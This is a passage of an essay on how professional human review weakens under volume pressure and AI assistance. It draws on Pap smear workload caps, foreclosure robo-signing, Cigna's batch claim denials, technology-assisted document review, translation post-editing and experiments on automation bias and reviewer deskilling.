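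According to Moriarty's summary of recent studies, sensitivity, the share of abnormal slides a reader identifies, falls as volume rises. She argued that if a laboratory wants 95% sensitivity and its readers achieve that only at 40 slides a day, the limit should be 40. Federal advisers heard both sides in 2012. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, wrote that almost any limit below 100 manual or 200 and 170 imaged slides would be an improvement, while Roberson (2012) pointed out that the 100-slide rule was older than automated screening and asked for flexibility.

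### AI cytology and its limits

Hologic's Genius system, which the FDA authorized in 2024, uses a neural network to select cells from a digital image of the slide. A cytotechnologist must still examine every case by looking at the whole gallery of selected cells, can examine the rest of the image, and should go back to the microscope if unsure. Each case counts as half a slide, so the limit is again 200 a day. Hologic's marketing page *Genius Digital Diagnostics System* advertises the half-slide count as a way to increase "workload potential."

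The main trial compared Genius with manual reading on 1,994 slides at four laboratories. According to Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), sensitivity for high-grade lesions and cancer rose from 74.0% to 81.5%, while the share of other slides correctly classified as having neither fell from 97.2% to 94.8%. At one laboratory, sensitivity for abnormalities of any kind fell from 93.2% to 87.7%. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* also reports that readers called a cancer slide negative in 4 of 96 readings with Genius and 1 of 96 without it. Those numbers are too small to show that Genius is worse at finding cancer, but they are a reason to keep checking whether it is.

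The trial provides weaker support for the limit of 200. It found almost no relation between speed and accuracy among 12 cytotechnologists, whose median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds a case. But some people are naturally faster than others, so comparing them doesn't show what happens when an employer makes the same person speed up. The cytotechnologists weren't working on the study full time, so it didn't test what they would miss near the end of a 200-case day. More than a third of the slides were abnormal, compared with two or three in a hundred in ordinary screening, where long runs of normal slides make it harder to stay alert.

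Readers were much slower in a smaller test at the University of Michigan. *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep Pap test screening* (Cantley, Jing and colleagues, 2024) describes how staff read 319 cases both with Genius and with a microscope. Their diagnoses matched the original ones in 62.1% of cases with Genius and 55.8% with a microscope. Cytotechnologists averaged 3.8 minutes a case with Genius and 7.1 minutes without it, or about 126 and 67 cases in eight hours. About half the cases were abnormal, and those presumably take longer, so routine work would go faster, but both figures are far below the legal limits of 200 and 100. One of the study's authors works for Hologic.

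New York has long had a stricter cap of 80 gynecologic slides a day, with exceptions of up to 96 for cytotechnologists who have shown they are accurate. In August 2026 the New York State Department of Health proposed raising the cap to 100 for everyone and removing the exception (*Specialty Requirements by Category*, 2026). Laboratories would still have to assess each reader every six months and recheck 10% of negative slides. But a cytotechnologist could read more than 80 slides a day without first showing they were accurate, unless the laboratory set them a lower limit.

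## Foreclosure affidavits, insurance denials, litigation documents and translation

The laboratories that rushed Pap smears still had somebody look at each slide. After the American housing crash, mortgage companies had employees swear to the contents of files they hadn't read, and a large health insurer had doctors sign denials in batches. Lawyers in large lawsuits also stopped reading all the documents, but they replaced that work with software and a statistical test. Most translators have no license and don't have to sign their work, so their clients can pay less for checking or stop paying for it.

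### Foreclosure affidavits

A mortgage servicer collects payments on a home loan and forecloses if the borrower stops paying. In 23 states and other jurisdictions, servicers had to go to court to foreclose, and judges routinely ruled without a trial. The judges relied on an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee of the servicer confirmed the debt from personal knowledge of the records. That employee was therefore supposed to be the human reviewer.

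Foreclosure cases grew much faster than the staff handling them. GAO's *Mortgage Foreclosures* (2011), by Congress's auditor, estimated that 4.63% of about 50 million first mortgages were in foreclosure in December 2010, more than four times the share in early 2006. Bank of America signed 4,000 documents in November 2009 and more than 64,000 in April 2010, according to HUD Office of Inspector General's *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012). The bank judged employees partly on how many documents they processed.

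Testimony from several companies describes what the signers did. The table draws on the inspector general's review, Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010) and *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*, a collection of testimony from the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica.

| Signer | Volume or speed | What the signer checked |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Stephan, GMAC Mortgage | 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month | Amounts owed, borrower's name, his authority to sign |
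| Erica Johnson-Seck, OneWest Bank | At most 30 seconds each | Did not read every document |
| Herman John Kennerty, Wells Fargo | Fewer than the other signers | Only the dates |
| Ten busiest signers, Bank of America | 31,000 to 78,000 documents each in two years | Many of the bank's signers checked only that the document named them |

Stephan testified that each affidavit took him five to ten minutes. He also said that about 400 documents arrived each day. At that speed they would have taken him at least 33 hours, and in an eight-hour day he would have had 72 seconds for each. His pay didn't depend on volume, so a bonus doesn't explain the haste.

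The signers also assumed someone else had done the checking. Stephan relied on the outside lawyers who prepared the affidavits, and Johnson-Seck relied on a contractor. A Chase employee testified to having "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge." At Bank of America, staff in India were supposed to verify the figures, but employees in the United States couldn't explain how. The bank's quality controllers checked that the name stamps were straight and legible.

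Thomas Cox, a volunteer lawyer, exposed the practice while defending a Maine homeowner. He noticed Stephan's name on several documents and questioned him under oath, according to ABA Journal's *How 2 Pro Bono Lawyers Uncovered Robo-Signer, Halting Foreclosures in 23 States*. Stephan had given similar testimony in Florida six months earlier. GAO reported that federal bank regulators had paid little attention to foreclosures, partly because they didn't consider them a serious risk to the banks.

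### How much harm robo-signing did

Most of the foreclosures seem to have had a valid basis, though banks went too far when they said they had not wrongly evicted anyone. Bank regulators examined about 2,800 files from 14 servicers for the Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS's *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011). They found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments and that the servicers generally had the documents they needed to foreclose. Where an affidavit gave the wrong amount, the difference was typically under $500, and slightly more than half of these errors did not hurt the borrower.

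The examiners also found a small number of foreclosures that should have stopped because the borrower had military protection, had just filed for bankruptcy or was in a trial loan modification. Stephan would probably have missed all three circumstances when he glanced at the balance. The examiners didn't analyze full payment histories, so they could also have missed borrowers whose payments the servicer had recorded wrongly. The review is good evidence that most debts were real, but not a reliable count of wrongful foreclosures.

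The consequences for the banks were much larger than the typical error in an affidavit. In 2012 the five largest servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 state attorneys general, which also covered other servicing abuses. The Justice Department's *$25 Billion Mortgage Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court* lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation of the new standards, or $5 million for some repeat violations. A federal judge also sentenced a former executive of Lender Processing Services, the contractor Johnson-Seck relied on, to five years in prison. The Justice Department's *Former Executive of Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. Sentenced to Five Years* describes a scheme involving more than a million fraudulently signed and notarized documents.

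The settlement's standards addressed the causes of nominal review. Mondaq's *Final Agreement Filed in Attorneys General $25 Billion Settlement with Servicers* notes that they banned volume-based pay. The *Settlement Term Sheet* (2014), from a later judgment against the servicer Ocwen under the same settlement, also requires signers to review reliable evidence of the default and employers to give them "reasonable time" for this. It doesn't specify a number of minutes, whereas the limit on Pap smears gave inspectors a specific number.

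An independent monitor enforced the standards by sampling. Each servicer's internal team tested loans, and outside firms retested them. The Office of Mortgage Settlement Oversight's *Original Servicers' Final Compliance Update* (2016) says samples generally assumed a 5% error rate and aimed for a margin of two percentage points with 95% confidence. The standard formula gives a sample of

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 456 loans.

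*Original Servicers' Final Compliance Update* (Smith, 2016) reports that none of the five servicers still under review failed any test in the third quarter of 2015. The testing that quarter took 176 professionals about 21,000 hours. The servicers' obligation to meet these standards ended the same quarter, although federal servicing rules still applied. Heavy penalties and outside testing seem to have produced compliance, but the results can't show whether it lasted without them.

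### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

Many states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, spent very little time on this step. The company's PxDx system flagged claims for tests and treatments that were not on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

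Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that period. For comparison, Cigna's internal targets in early 2022 allowed four minutes for a prior authorization, a decision made before treatment, according to a later ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a physicians' group. Some doctors complained that four minutes was too short.

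One of the batch denials was for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician insured through Cigna. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no previous deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it about seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

Former Cigna executives said that processing a medical denial normally could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company had often paid small claims without review. The required doctor's review therefore protected patients partly by making denials expensive. PxDx removed that protection by letting doctors sign denials in batches, though it kept the doctor's signature.

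In 2014 Cigna expected that adding a nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a proper review had cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, so adding the test would have saved money only if the doctors didn't really review the claims.

Patients seldom made insurers review a denial again. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. Rogin, reporting for PBS, cited federal data showing that customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million insurance denials in 2021. When so few patients appeal, an insurer learns little about its mistakes and has little financial reason to look for them.

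Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said that PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the company had not examined claims. It added that these decisions came after treatment, so they affected who paid and didn't stop patients from getting care. The distinction is fair, although a patient who expects a surprise bill may avoid the next test. Alan Muney, who helped design the system, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. The published figures don't include an error rate, so many of the denials may have been correct under the patients' plans.

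### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, arguing in part that state law already required a licensed physician competent in the relevant field to make such denials. Even these patients couldn't reliably tell whether PxDx, the system they sued over, had handled their claims. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) found that the claims of three of the six named plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. Cigna had an affidavit on this point, and the plaintiffs had no evidence against it.

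Courthouse News Service's *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that the judge let some claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed, given Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. Cigna maintains that the lawsuits rest on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In August 2026, more than three years after the lawsuit began, the court had not decided whether batch signing was lawful. The parties were still gathering evidence and asked for a schedule under which arguments over whether the case could be a class action would continue until March 2027.

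California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more specific than the older law. It bars software from denying, delaying or changing care based on medical necessity. A licensed clinician must make that decision after considering the patient's own clinical history and circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation. A doctor who never opens the file would have trouble meeting that requirement, but the law sets no minimum review time and no limit on how many cases a doctor can decide in a day.

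Texas followed in 2025 by banning the use of automated systems to make adverse decisions, even in part. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical denial individually and use independent judgment. These state laws generally don't apply to the large part of the American insurance market in which employers pay their workers' claims themselves, because federal law governs those plans.

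These laws mostly leave insurers free to approve claims automatically. This is a sensible place to save reviewers' time, because an insurer loses money on a mistaken approval and so has its own reason to look for them, whereas a mistaken denial harms the patient.

Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, began a trial of a similar arrangement in January 2026. Under its WISeR model, technology companies use AI to help screen requests in six states for selected services, such as skin substitutes and certain knee operations. Only a licensed clinician may decide that a request doesn't meet Medicare's coverage rules. But Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for quality, so they gain from refusals. The time clinicians spend on reviews and the share of refusals overturned on appeal would be better evidence of real review than clinicians'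 signatures.

### Documents in lawsuits

In an American lawsuit, each side must give the other the relevant documents it asks for. Law firms once paid teams of lawyers to read the files page by page, which became very expensive as companies accumulated email. The RAND study *Where the Money Goes* (Pace and Zakaras, 2012) found that review accounted for about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents.

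In predictive coding, also called technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant. Software learns from the labels and ranks the remaining documents. The lawyers correct its choices over several rounds, then examine a random sample of the documents it would exclude. They judge the result mainly by recall, the share of all relevant documents that the process finds.

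Suppose a company has 100,000 documents, of which 5,000 are relevant. The software selects 5,000, and lawyers who read them find that 4,000 are relevant. The software's recall, the share of all relevant documents that it selected, is 4,000 ÷ 5,000, or 80%. In a real case nobody knows the total in advance, so the lawyers read a random 1,900 of the 95,000 rejected documents. If they find 20 relevant ones, they estimate that the rejected set contains about 1,000. With a sample this small, true recall could plausibly be from about 72% to 87%, assuming the lawyers label every document correctly.

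Lawyers miss relevant documents even when they read every page, so manual review isn't necessarily safer. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared manual and technology-assisted review on five search tasks using emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. The technology-assisted reviews found 77% of relevant documents on average, compared with 59% for manual review. About 85% of the documents they selected were relevant, compared with 32% for manual review, and they required people to read only 1.9% of the collection.

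The difference in precision (the share of selected documents that were relevant) was statistically significant, but the difference in recall wasn't. Cormack had also led the team whose system handled most of the tasks. The study is still strong evidence that the old check was much worse than it looked, and that some well-run automated reviews could at least match it with a small fraction of the effort.

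Courts accepted the method fairly quickly. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved its use on about three million emails, under a plan that included a random check of 2,399 rejected documents. He wrote in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015) that courts would now let a party use the method if it wanted to. England's High Court approved it in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property* (2016). In the lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages, some reviewed under a technology-assisted protocol agreed with the patients' lawyers, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

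An opponent with a reason to find errors probably helped keep the new check reliable. The other side can negotiate the sampling plan, notice that an email mentioned in one document is missing from the rest, and ask the judge for penalties. But it normally can't search the rejected documents itself. Manual review also faced opponents, and it still missed a lot. Grossman and Cormack's results came from a research exercise without a real opponent, so an adversary isn't needed to explain the software's accuracy.

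In principle, a homeowner could challenge a foreclosure affidavit. Cox uncovered Stephan's signing habits because he was willing to question Stephan without charging his client. An opponent is a much better safeguard when both sides have lawyers and enough at stake to use them. Even then, firms rarely publish the recall they achieve, so the evidence that courts accepted the method is stronger than the evidence that quality held in every case.

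### Translators and machine output

Anyone can work as a translator in most fields, although courts and some governments require certified or sworn translators for certain documents. Clients who can't read the finished text usually can't judge its quality, which makes translation a credence good, and few licensing rules protect them. Many agencies now pay translators to correct machine output, called post-editing, at a lower rate per word than for a new translation.

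The lower rate can reduce the quality of the check. A hypothetical translator who produces 400 words an hour at 10 cents a word earns $40 an hour. At 5 cents a word for correcting machine output, the translator must correct 800 words an hour to earn the same. If the translator can correct only 600 words an hour carefully, the choice is to accept $30 an hour or read less carefully. If the translator reads less carefully, the agency can still say that a person reviewed the text, even though no rule has changed.

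In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative AI and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely to respond. *Lost in Translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) used American employment data to estimate that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have been created between 2010 and 2023 if the use of machine translation had not grown. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so the estimate is weak evidence about the effect of the newest systems.

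Publishers have tried AI translation both with and without human review. In 2024 the Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning announced a trial of AI-assisted translation, with human editing, for fewer than ten commercial novels. Amazon's Kindle Translate, introduced in November 2025, lets self-publishing authors release machine translations after an automatic accuracy check. Amazon labels these books, so this is closer to openly removing human review than to keeping it in name only. Many would probably never have had a human translator, since a professional translation can cost more than a self-published novel earns.

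Whether this is acceptable depends heavily on the language and the text. A 2024 study in *Pediatrics* by Brewster and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Google Translate did about as well as professional translators on hospital discharge instructions in Spanish and Portuguese, but worse in Haitian Creole. Newer systems may have narrowed that gap. A 2024 federal rule requires American health providers that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical texts. The rule doesn't regulate the translator's pay or time, so a hospital could technically comply by buying the cheapest post-editing available.

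### When checks fade and when something better replaces them

Companies kept the signature in foreclosures and insurance denials because the law or their own rules required it, while most of the harm from careless signing fell on people who rarely challenged it. Translation usually had no such requirement, so buyers could cut the work openly. These outcomes fit the view that cost pressure removes the parts of a check that the buyer or regulator can't see. They also give some support to the view that liability matters, since mortgage servicers changed their practices once an outside monitor could test their files and each violation could cost them $1 million.

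Document review went better mainly because lawyers could test the new method and the old one on the same files and see which made more errors. A law firm that wants to stop reading AI-drafted contracts could run a similar test, but it is harder to judge whether a contract is safe for a client to sign than whether a document is relevant to a lawsuit, and missing one clause can matter more than missing many emails.

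Four cases can't show how often professional checks weaken. Foreclosures and PxDx are well documented because a lawyer or journalist uncovered outrageous conduct. A company that dropped a useless check without hurting anyone would not have been investigated, nor would one whose errors went unnoticed. The evidence on predictive coding is biased in the other direction, because people who develop or sell a method have reason to publish its successes.

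The regulators' foreclosure review is less vulnerable to this problem because it covered 14 companies that together held more than two-thirds of the mortgage servicing market. It found weak quality control at all 14 and inadequate procedures for signing affidavits at most of them. Nominal review had therefore become normal across much of the industry before Cox questioned Stephan. An equivalent review of AI-assisted work would examine a random selection of firms, including those with no complaints against them.

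## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

The foreclosure signers missed errors because they barely looked at the files. A qualified person who does examine AI work will catch some of its errors, but experiments suggest that the share can be low and that people sometimes make good work worse. These experiments usually measure how well someone does a task with AI's help, so most don't reproduce professional review. Only a few plant errors and measure how people respond.

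### Editing strong AI work

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 AI models or with none. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report and evaluating vendor contracts. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7, and a grade of 5 or higher doubled the participant's pay.

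In Merali's study, people scored an average of 3.52 on self-contained analytical tasks without AI and 4.34 with it. The models' unedited answers improved steadily as the models got bigger, and the best averaged above 6. But people who worked with AI scored about 4.35 whether the model was weak or strong. They improved on the weak models' answers, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7 unedited, but did worse than the strongest models did alone. The often-repeated claim that quality stopped rising once people edited the output is accurate for these tasks. Merali didn't make the same comparison for tasks that required other software.

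The participants did the whole task with a chatbot rather than only reviewing its work, so some of the loss may come from poor prompts rather than bad editing. Still, participants with one of the strongest models could probably have doubled their pay by submitting its answer unchanged, and most evidently didn't realize how good it was. Merali's results suggest that the chance of a reviewer wrongly changing correct work, *f* in the earlier formula for harmful review, can be high when the AI is better at the task than the reviewer.

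A trial in Colorado's unemployment insurance office found no such damage, but no benefit either. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) had eight adjudicators write follow-up questions for old claims, alternating between weeks with and without an AI system that drafted the questions. Senior staff compared the 788 resulting drafts without knowing who or what had written each one. With AI, the adjudicators saved an average of four seconds per draft, a statistically insignificant difference, and the quality was no better. All eight still said the tool was useful.

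The staff preferred the AI's unedited questions to the office's original ones in 54% of comparisons and preferred the originals in 31%. The questions adjudicators wrote without AI also beat the originals, by 56% to 26%, so the AI's lead is not clear evidence against the adjudicators. These adjudicators may have been better than average, or more careful because researchers were watching, and they had no backlog. The trial used a small model that could run on the agency's own secure system, and it included no planted errors, so it provides little evidence of how many mistakes the adjudicators would catch in a stronger model's work.

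### Hundreds of experiments combined

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In their 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, the gain was 0.64 and the shortfall was 0.23, so newer systems don't seem to have eliminated the shortfall.

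These averages cover tasks from writing stories to making diagnoses, and the results vary widely. AI agents also chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks. The comparison with the better of the two is demanding, because a firm often doesn't know in advance which will be better. I would not read the shortfall as an estimate of what a lawyer's review adds.

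*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with access to a language model scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. It also reports that people tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

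### Physicians given wrong advice

Experiments with deliberately wrong advice come closer to measuring *d*, the chance that a reviewer catches an error. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports another experiment, in which clinicians diagnosed autism with a decision support tool that was sometimes wrong.

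The last column of the table shows the AI error rate below which the invented firm stops reviewing. This threshold is $200 ÷ (catch rate × $10,000), where the catch rate is taken to be the share of correct answers when the advice was wrong.

| Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Invented firm stops reviewing below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 10.1% |
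| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% | 8.1% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% | 4.4% |
| Clinicians diagnosing autism | 62.5% | 40.0% | 5.0% |

Experience helped the radiologists, but even the best group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The autism result is weaker evidence, because the tool may have failed on cases that were also hard for people.

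In the 2025 trial mentioned earlier, of physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course, researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's advice on three of six written cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the 22 physicians offered the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the 22 offered only sound advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. Physicians could choose whether to consult the AI, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

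Because the comparison group had good AI advice, part of the gap could come from the physicians with flawed advice lacking that help. The trial can't show whether they did worse than they would have done alone.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

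In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong, and physicians kept their answer in 31 of them. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the sources at random, so physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support in them. The numbers are also small. Still, lawyers should probably worry about this result, because a false legal argument that cites a real case could be much harder to reject than one that cites nothing.

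Two trials are more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings by pathologists, and only 12 readings met the trial's definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they might have misread some of those slides without AI. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary practice, doctors who received AI assessments wrote notes nearly indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. They apparently weren't copying the AI, but they might still have missed its mistakes.

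### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer who relies on AI every day might gradually become worse at judging its work. The best-known evidence comes from Polish colonoscopy centers, where doctors had begun using AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies done there without AI in a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. *Augmentation or erosion* recounts their finding that doctors detected at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these patients before the centers introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards.

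The study compared two periods and didn't assign anyone to use AI, so something besides AI use may have changed between them. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) gave this as a reason not to blame AI alone.

A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. For inexperienced doctors the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase almost disappeared after adjustment for which doctor did each procedure.

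The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop. Another colonoscopy study found learning rather than skill loss, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Skill loss from using AI is therefore a real possibility but not an established effect. All of these doctors had learned the procedure before they got the AI, so the studies don't settle the earlier worry about trainees.

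### Software reviewers with twice the work

Laboratory studies last a few hours, but a study by He and colleagues covers 28 months of work by developers who were told to double their output. Over that time, the total number of code changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month both before and after, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The company's total number of commented reviews rose by roughly two-thirds, but the number of changes rose faster, so the share of changes that got a commented human review fell from 39% to 21%. Reviewers seem to have a fairly fixed capacity for careful reading and to approve the rest without it.

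The flat share of changes that the company later reversed is weak evidence that no errors got past review. Developers reverse a change only after someone notices the damage and traces it to that change, and even then they may fix it with a new change instead. A security hole or badly organized code can go unnoticed for years. Output also doubled, so a flat share means more reversals in total. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than changes overall, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixed old defects or new ones made by AI.

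Open-source projects show a similar decline in human review, though mostly among the heaviest users of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organizations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes without traceable AI use. Among contributors who ran fleets of AI agents, that share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The gap in review rates between AI-written and other changes was smaller and disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may have more to do with who wrote the code than with AI.

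### Why rare errors are hardest to catch

AI errors are becoming rarer but are still hard to predict. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a photograph. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then grouped the questions into sets of four close variants, and a model passed a set only if it answered all four variants correctly four times each. The same five models passed an average of only 85.8% of the sets.

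The study used questions that some model had already failed, so these figures don't estimate the error rate in legal or medical work. When one of the 12 best models failed in a set of four variants, it usually failed on only one of them. A reviewer who finds a few similar items correct therefore can't safely assume that the next one is. About 40% of the wrong answers were near misses, such as a count that was off by one, and most contained no expression of doubt.

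Running the AI again would expose some errors, but roughly half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong every time. A second model might not help much, since different models tended to fail on the same variant. In one set, 15 of 18 models failed on the same question. People were best at the visual questions, where the models were worst, and made more mistakes in logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right. This difference is a good argument for keeping a person involved in some checks, but reviewers may look in the wrong places if they expect AI to make the mistakes a junior colleague would.

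When errors are rare, it also becomes reasonable for reviewers to ignore a suspicion. Suppose a reviewer becomes suspicious of 60% of faulty drafts and 5% of correct ones. If 20% of drafts are faulty, three out of four suspicions are justified. If 1% are faulty, only about one in nine is, and the reviewer spends most of the follow-up time confirming that the AI was right. A sensible reviewer with a deadline will start to follow up less often, and so will catch a smaller share of the errors. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey gave a related explanation of automation bias in 2010, attributing it to how people divide limited attention.

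Reviewers also get little practice at catching errors. Someone who reviews four drafts a day at a 1% error rate sees one faulty draft about every 25 working days. To estimate that person's catch rate to within ten percentage points, the firm would need about 92 known errors, assuming the true rate is near 60%, and collecting them would take more than nine years. The experiments on wrong advice had enough errors to measure because 30% to 50% of the advice was made wrong. Reviewers in real offices see errors less often, so they could well do worse than the physicians in those experiments, though they could also do better because real patients and clients give them more reason to care.

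### What raises the catch rate

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, seems to help less than hoped. The physicians in Chanda's study all did this, but they still gave up correct answers when the AI's sources looked convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians used AI either before or after forming their own opinion. Physicians did better with either method than with ordinary reference materials, but not clearly better than the AI alone. The study that Kahn mentions favored having physicians give their opinion after seeing the AI's, which conflicts with Mitchell's advice.

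Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's answer also takes a reviewer about as long as doing the task. That may be acceptable for a scan that a radiologist can read in a minute. For the tasks in OpenAI's benchmark, it would mean 404 minutes of work instead of a 109-minute review, and few firms would pay for that.

Explanations can raise average accuracy while lowering the share of AI errors that reviewers catch. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers. But in a trial by Jabbour and colleagues, also described in *AI Consilium*, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with visual explanations. These findings are compatible because, if an AI is right 95% of the time, anything that makes people accept its answers more readily will usually help them but will also let more of its errors through. A firm that measures only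 overall accuracy would not detect the increase in missed errors.

More time probably helps, but none of these experiments randomly varied how long people had to review AI work. The evidence is indirect. For example, Colorado adjudicators did better without a backlog, and Pap smear readers missed more when they read more slides. Dividing the work between people and AI also looks promising. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when each handled different parts of a task, though the experiments that did this may have differed from the others in other ways.

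Feedback and planted errors have less evidence behind them than their popularity as remedies suggests. The closest experiment is Dell'Acqua (2022), cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Recruiters with a high-quality AI examined résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. This suggests that seeing mistakes keeps people alert. But the experiment didn't test planting occasional errors in a good tool and telling people afterwards which ones they had missed, so the effect of such a program on professionals is still a guess.

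The argument for using planted errors to measure reviewers is much stronger, because the firm knows where the errors are. With one planted error for every fifty real drafts, a reviewer who handles a thousand drafts a year would face twenty. The firm could then estimate that reviewer's catch rate with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, which is enough to identify someone who catches almost nothing. Pooling the results of five reviewers would reduce the margin to about ten points in a year. A sole practitioner would need almost five years to reach the same precision, and would need someone else to plant the errors.

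## Law: invented citations, fixed prices and AI-run firms

Courts publish their decisions, so law has the best public record of professionals failing to check AI. Since 2023, judges in dozens of countries have found that court papers cited cases that don't exist. But the record mostly covers this kind of error, and most legal work never reaches a judge.

### Who has to check

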